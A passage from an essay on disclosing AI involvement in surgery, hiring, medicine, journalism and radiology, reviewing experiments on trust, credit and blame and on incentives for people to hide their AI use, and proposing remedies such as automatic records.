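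The last objection is that patients need only the surgeon's name, because the surgeon answers for everything. In studies that Hashimoto and colleagues cite, surgeons generally accept that they are the "captain of the ship". Courts have often refused to excuse doctors who relied on faulty software or guidelines. Esposito and colleagues similarly hold that surgeons can't delegate their professional liability to a machine, and must be able to switch to conventional surgery if it fails.

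This is a good argument for having a surgeon who is responsible for the whole operation, and patients want that too. All the Vanderbilt participants expected the surgeon to be in the room even if the robot performed the surgical actions. But having a responsible surgeon doesn't help a patient decide whether to agree to the robot, and it can leave an injured patient with a claim against the wrong party. If the display was wrong and a careful surgeon could not have noticed, the surgeon may not have been negligent, and the patient's claim is against the manufacturer. Surgeons also have an interest in records that show what information the machine gave them.

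A surgeon's ties to the manufacturer may also matter. Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. A patient who knew about these payments might weigh his recommendation differently, though they do not show that he used the system wrongly. Patients in the US who know about the federal Open Payments database can look up such payments there.

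### How far surgery is a guide

The surveys suggest that telling people "we use AI" would not be enough in other joint decisions either. Two-fifths of the people in a surgical clinic imagined an automated robot when a surgeon was at the controls. A job applicant told that "AI supports our recruitment" could just as easily imagine software that rejects applicants or software that only schedules interviews. The description of the AI's role has to be specific enough to rule out wrong guesses.

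Surgical patients have advantages that job applicants lack. They meet the surgeon beforehand, can ask questions, and can refuse the robot, sometimes having the same operation without it. An applicant can usually refuse an employer's software only by not applying. The patient and the surgeon also both want the operation to succeed, whereas an employer that fills the vacancy with a good candidate loses little by wrongly rejecting another. Employers therefore have less reason than surgeons to volunteer what the machine did, which is an argument for a legal duty to disclose it.

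A stroke after a sinus operation also alerts people that something may have gone wrong, so they investigate, and some file a report with the regulator. By contrast, the applicant whom the software ranked 12th out of 500 because of a mistake about their management experience got the same letter as applicants it had ranked correctly. Even a count as crude as the one for TruDi would be hard to compile for hiring software, because few of the people harmed by the software would know they had something to report.

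In other ways hiring is the easier case. Most of the process takes place on computers, so the employer can record it easily, and there are no movements to measure many times a second. The employer can also rerun the ranking if the job is still open, whereas a surgeon can't redo an operation from the start. A good record can help an injured patient get compensation and can warn other surgeons, but it can't undo the injury.

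## How people react when the AI's part is disclosed

Patients, applicants and readers usually learn about an AI system's part only if someone who used it tells them. People's willingness to do so depends partly on how much trust and credit they lose, and how much blame they receive, for admitting it. Researchers have measured these effects, mostly with short invented scenarios that differ only in what participants learn about the AI.

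### Trust in people who disclose

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every experiment, participants trusted people or firms less when they disclosed using AI for a task than when they did not. For example, a university news article, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports that trust was 16% lower for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% lower for a firm that disclosed AI use in its advertisements and 20% lower for a graphic designer.

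Trust fell even when the person disclosing AI use said that it had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary, and even among people who often used AI themselves. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons. They first asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance who works as a human resources manager tells them she has started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants and shortlist candidates. They asked whether her disclosure was socially inappropriate, and 76 people (58%) had concerns. Some thought she was avoiding her job, and one objected that she would not see "the real person beneath" the numbers. Because the answers were mostly about her use of ChatGPT, it is unclear how much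 people objected to the disclosure and how much to the use itself.

In Schilke and Reimann's second study, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some also learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 for the others, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations. A replication found the same pattern. Participants who knew about ChatGPT saw the director's conduct as less typical and the director as less committed and less sincere. Schilke and Reimann expect this loss of trust to shrink as using AI comes to seem normal.

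A fall in trust may be justified. Whether students should trust AI-assisted grades less, for example, depends on how well the AI grades and how closely the professor checks its work. The experiments measured how far trust fell but did not assess how much trust was warranted.

In some studies, people react better when AI involvement is disclosed. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries as more trustworthy and of higher quality when they knew a language model had been involved. When they didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for telltale words such as "delve" instead of judging the science. Many of these experts already favoured disclosure, so they may have taken it as a sign of integrity. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure had negative effects in studies of news but both positive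 and negative effects in advertising, and notes that this evidence comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

According to Schilke and Reimann, people lose more trust in someone whose AI use is exposed by others than in someone who discloses it. The computer games store Steam makes developers disclose generative AI, and developers there complain that the label alone attracts bad reviews, however little AI they used. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) found that disclosing only part of the AI's role did not help developers either. If they disclosed AI-generated sound and players then noticed AI flaws in the pictures, players reacted as if they had caught the developers hiding it. Researchers can't separate anger at concealment from dislike of AI art in reviews, as they can in the experiments.

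### Messages from the doctor

Patients' reactions to AI-drafted messages matter for rules like California's, which don't require a notice once a doctor has read the message. Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Medicine*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice labelled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a physician.

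Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a milder reaction among more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke University Health System, who read replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. They rated the AI's drafts about 0.3 points higher than human ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by less than that, and more than three-quarters were satisfied whoever they were told had written it. A clinic would therefore lose little goodwill by keeping the notice on messages a doctor has reviewed. Neither study used replies to the participants' own medical questions, where an error would have mattered to them.

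### Credit for the person and the machine

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers. Each imagined writing a text at work with a partner, either a colleague or an AI system, and answered 18 questions about how much authorship credit the partner deserved. Their ratings varied with the kind and amount of the contribution and with who took the initiative, for example whether the partner volunteered something or responded to a request. A bare credit line would not have captured these distinctions. Participants gave the AI less credit than the colleague for equivalent contributions.

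This is defensible if credit is partly a reward, or goes to someone who can answer for the text, since an AI system isn't rewarded by credit and can't answer for what it writes. But it means that a reader who sees no AI credited can't conclude that the AI did little. He and colleagues also describe a study by Draxler and colleagues in which people wrote postcards to a friend. They were less likely to declare an AI's help than another person's, although they didn't think they had authored the AI's text. Still, in one part of that research, 61.5% of participants thought that people should have to declare AI's involvement.

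People who disclose that they used a standard language model can expect less credit for a good result than if they had used one trained further on their own writing, but no less blame for a bad result. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,802 people across the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged people who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard model, a personalised model or no AI. For beneficial results, users of the personalised model got more credit than users of the standard one. For harmful results, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people who had used either model more than people who had used none.

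### Why journalists kept quiet

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, interviewed 27 managers, editors and front-line journalists involved in the early adoption of AI in Chinese newsrooms. Journalists often used AI privately for daily tasks and relied on their own judgement to keep its use within professional standards. Their employers had invested heavily in building AI systems but had given far less attention to how colleagues should use them together.

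Ye explains that journalists feared colleagues would see their AI use as a sign of laziness and weak editorial rigour. Ye coined the phrase "dark forest of effort" for the result, in which workers hide how they work and see only each other's finished products, so a newsroom never gets to discuss which uses are acceptable. Office workers can face the same pressure. Those interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) treated the ability to remove signs of AI use as proof of expertise. Interviews like these can reveal why people conceal their AI use, but not how many do.

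Undisclosed AI use can also harm people outside the organisation. An editor who doesn't know that a model summarised an interview has less reason to check the summary against the recording. If the summary misquotes someone, the newspaper can't tell them how the error happened because it doesn't know. The EU's disclosure exemption for reviewed text relies on the same editor to catch the mistake.

### The radiologist and the missed bleeding

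When a decision goes wrong, a record of what the AI found can change who gets the blame. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented malpractice cases, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. In one, a radiologist fails to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delays treatment, and the patient dies. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions. These are the rounded results for the brain case:

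| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | 34% |
| The AI found the bleeding | 73% |
| The AI found it, and how often its alerts are false | 49% |

The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in every version. Adding the AI's correct finding raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 points, and adding the rate of false alerts lowered it by about 24. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, also reports that people judged the radiologist less harshly when given error rates. The effect was smaller in the chest case.

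Error rates matter because jurors see only the one alert that was right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 9 of those and 91 healthy ones. Then 91 of its 100 alerts are false, and a radiologist who dismisses one is usually correct. The radiologist should still look at the scan before dismissing an alert, since nine of the flagged patients are bleeding. But jurors who know the error rate can see that disagreeing with the software is a normal part of the job.

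The researchers then varied when the radiologist read the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 participants judged a case involving a 50-year-old patient. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Both versions ended in the same wrong conclusion. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient after the single reading and 52.9% after the double reading. The comparison figure of 56.3% for a case without AI matches the first experiment, so it was probably carried over from it.

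Recording professionals' first view before the AI's recommendation appears can therefore protect them as well as help measure the AI's effect. That gives them a reason to accept such a record. But the participants read a summary by themselves, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. According to AJMC (2026), a health care news site, nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. Bernstein told Penn State that he expects perceptions to keep changing.

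These results give hospitals and doctors two bad incentives. A radiologist can lower the risk of a lawsuit by agreeing with doubtful alerts, which leads to unnecessary tests. A hospital can lower its risk by not keeping the alerts that its radiologists dismissed, but an injured patient would then lose the evidence that the AI had flagged the bleeding.

### Blame when a driver shares control

In a study by Awad and colleagues (2020), participants judged hypothetical crashes in which two drivers sharing control of a car killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

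Beckers and colleagues (2022) used descriptions of crashes in partly automated cars to test whether people blame a driver less when automation has put them in a difficult position. Participants recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they still mainly blamed the driver. Telling people how little time a driver had may therefore be fair but do little to reduce that blame. In the radiology experiments, by contrast, a single fact about the software's reliability shifted judgements considerably.

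The Benavides jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. That fits the experiments, but the driver had also looked away to find his phone, so the split doesn't prove that the jury was too lenient towards the machine. Surveys about surgical robots similarly found that some people blame the surgeon even when the robot made the decisions.

### Whether a fuller statement helps

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, compared a one-line statement about AI with a detailed one. Forty people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a statement. One group then saw lines such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other saw a paragraph listing what the AI had done, stating that human editors had reviewed the article, and giving an address for reporting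 errors. The researchers excluded six people who had not noticed or read a statement at least once, although they had instructions to read it.

| Measure, for the remaining 34 people | No statement | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles, out of 15 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
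| Paid to see the source, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The detailed statement lowered trust in lifestyle articles and reduced subscriptions, while the one-line statement had no significant effect on either. Both statements led more people to spend one of their tokens on seeing the source, although many said they were just curious about the topic. Twenty-two people said they preferred the detailed statement, and 11 preferred the single line. Fifteen people suggested a short notice that opens to show more.

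In this small study, only 18 people saw the detailed version, so the lowest subscription figure, 22% for articles that AI had largely written, represents four people. The session without a statement always came first, so tiredness or growing suspicion may also have affected the results. The two statements also differed in content. For lightly edited articles, the short one mentioned "an extra layer" of editing, while the long one said that AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to hearing about more AI use, not to a longer text.

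Evidence from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter suggests that specific statements about AI use can reduce the losses that follow disclosure. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after August 2023, when the site began requiring creators to describe their use of AI. After the change, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than expected from the change in other projects' results. Among projects with a statement, the losses were greater when AI had produced most of the output or the tone was very upbeat, and smaller when the statement was specific or sounded personal and honest. Four online experiments supported these patterns. Clear explanations made the creator seem more competent and eased suspicion of "AI washing" (deceptive claims about AI).

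It is not known how much of the 39.8% fall was caused by disclosure itself. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by keywords, so the group includes projects selling AI products as well as projects that used AI to make something else. Only 1,220 of the roughly 5,300 projects in the group over the two years carried a disclosure statement. Some of the fall may reflect a general loss of enthusiasm for AI projects.

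The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kickstarter creators were asking strangers for money, and a vague statement left backers to guess whether the creator could deliver. News readers only had to decide whether to rely on a short article. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of research on labels, notes that most studies examine how viewers interpret a label, and fewer examine which details the people who made the work are willing to disclose.

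A disclosure should be judged by whether it helps the affected person decide what to do, not by its effect on trust or sales. Nobody has yet asked rejected applicants whether being told "software ranked you 300th and nobody read your application" helped them decide. That statement would probably reduce trust in the employer more than "we use AI" would, but it would be far more useful to the applicant.

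### When concealment pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) expresses the incentive problem with two discounts. Viewers value labelled AI work at a fraction f of its quality. If a creator hides AI use and the platform detects it, viewers also multiply the value by a second fraction, k. Adding a probability p of detection gives a simple comparison. A creator whose work is worth 1 gets f by disclosing and, on average, (1 − p) + p × f × k by concealing. Concealment pays whenever

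**p < (1 − f) / (1 − f × k)**

| Value kept after disclosure (f) | Further factor if caught (k) | Concealment pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 77% |

An f of 0.8 roughly matches the graphic designers' 20% loss of trust, and an f of 0.6 roughly matches the Kickstarter projects' loss of funds. The values of k are invented, because the published accounts report only that exposure is worse than disclosure. Even so, the required chance of being caught is high, and a recruiter who pastes CVs into a private chatbot at home faces almost no chance of being caught.

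The case for hiding AI use weakens with repetition. If each concealed use carries a 10% risk of discovery, someone who conceals ten uses has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. People also have motives to disclose that the formula leaves out, including honesty and professional pride. Half of the news readers said they would think better of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI. But the people affected by a decision rarely reward disclosure directly. Rejected applicants don't buy anything from the recruiter, and a police officer gains nothing from a defendant's good opinion.

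### Remedies and their weaknesses

Ye's proposal to protect people who disclose AI use addresses the fear of punishment. A newsroom could promise not to discipline reporters for admitting to AI summaries, and could keep crediting them for checking sources. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach to a confidential system run by NASA avoid a penalty for it under certain conditions. But an employer can't order colleagues or readers to keep trusting someone, and trust fell in the experiments. Confidential reports also leave the affected person uninformed, even though the institution can learn from them. If a recruiter admits that a chatbot chose the shortlist, the protection should cover the recruiter's job but should not extend to the shortlist.

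Another remedy is to make everyone disclose. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes two findings that support this. Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb profiles as written by AI or by humans. Presenting the profiles as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed that the set contained both kinds. Other researchers found that when only some items carry a warning, readers find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained, so inconsistent disclosure rules give an advantage to people who don't disclose.

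A universal duty to disclose fails if nobody enforces it. Schilke and Reimann warn that only honest people would then be disadvantaged. Some Linux developers made a similar complaint about their credit lines. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure in research, also saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody could verify what authors wrote. And if every organisation prints the same sentence, people will ignore it. Some of Prajod's participants compared long AI statements to the cookie notices they accept without reading. A duty to describe the AI's role avoids part of this problem, because the applicants ranked 12th and 300th would receive different sentences even if every employer used AI.

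Organisations could also wait for AI use to become ordinary. Schilke and Reimann recommend making it normal and legitimate at work, although according to a University of Arizona article, nobody knows whether the penalty for disclosing it will fade. If the penalty fades, people will have less reason to hide AI use, but affected people may also stop asking about it, even when AI decided the outcome.

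Automatic records don't depend on courage or memory, both of which are unreliable. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people developed ideas with and without a chatbot and tried to recall a week later which were which. They were least accurate when AI had supplied either the idea or the elaboration but not both. An honest recruiter who fills in a disclosure form a month after a hiring round could easily get it wrong.

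People who expect blame may still avoid automatic records, as Ye warns, or configure their tools to store little. The radiology experiments suggest that storing the software's error rate and the person's own first view alongside the AI's output could partly address this, because these facts make the person's conduct understandable. Employers and hospitals also need a reason to keep a log that may be used against them. A court could count a missing log against the organisation that should have kept it, much as the EU's revised product liability rules allow when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. Deleting the radiologist's dismissed alerts would then no longer be safer for the hospital than keeping them.
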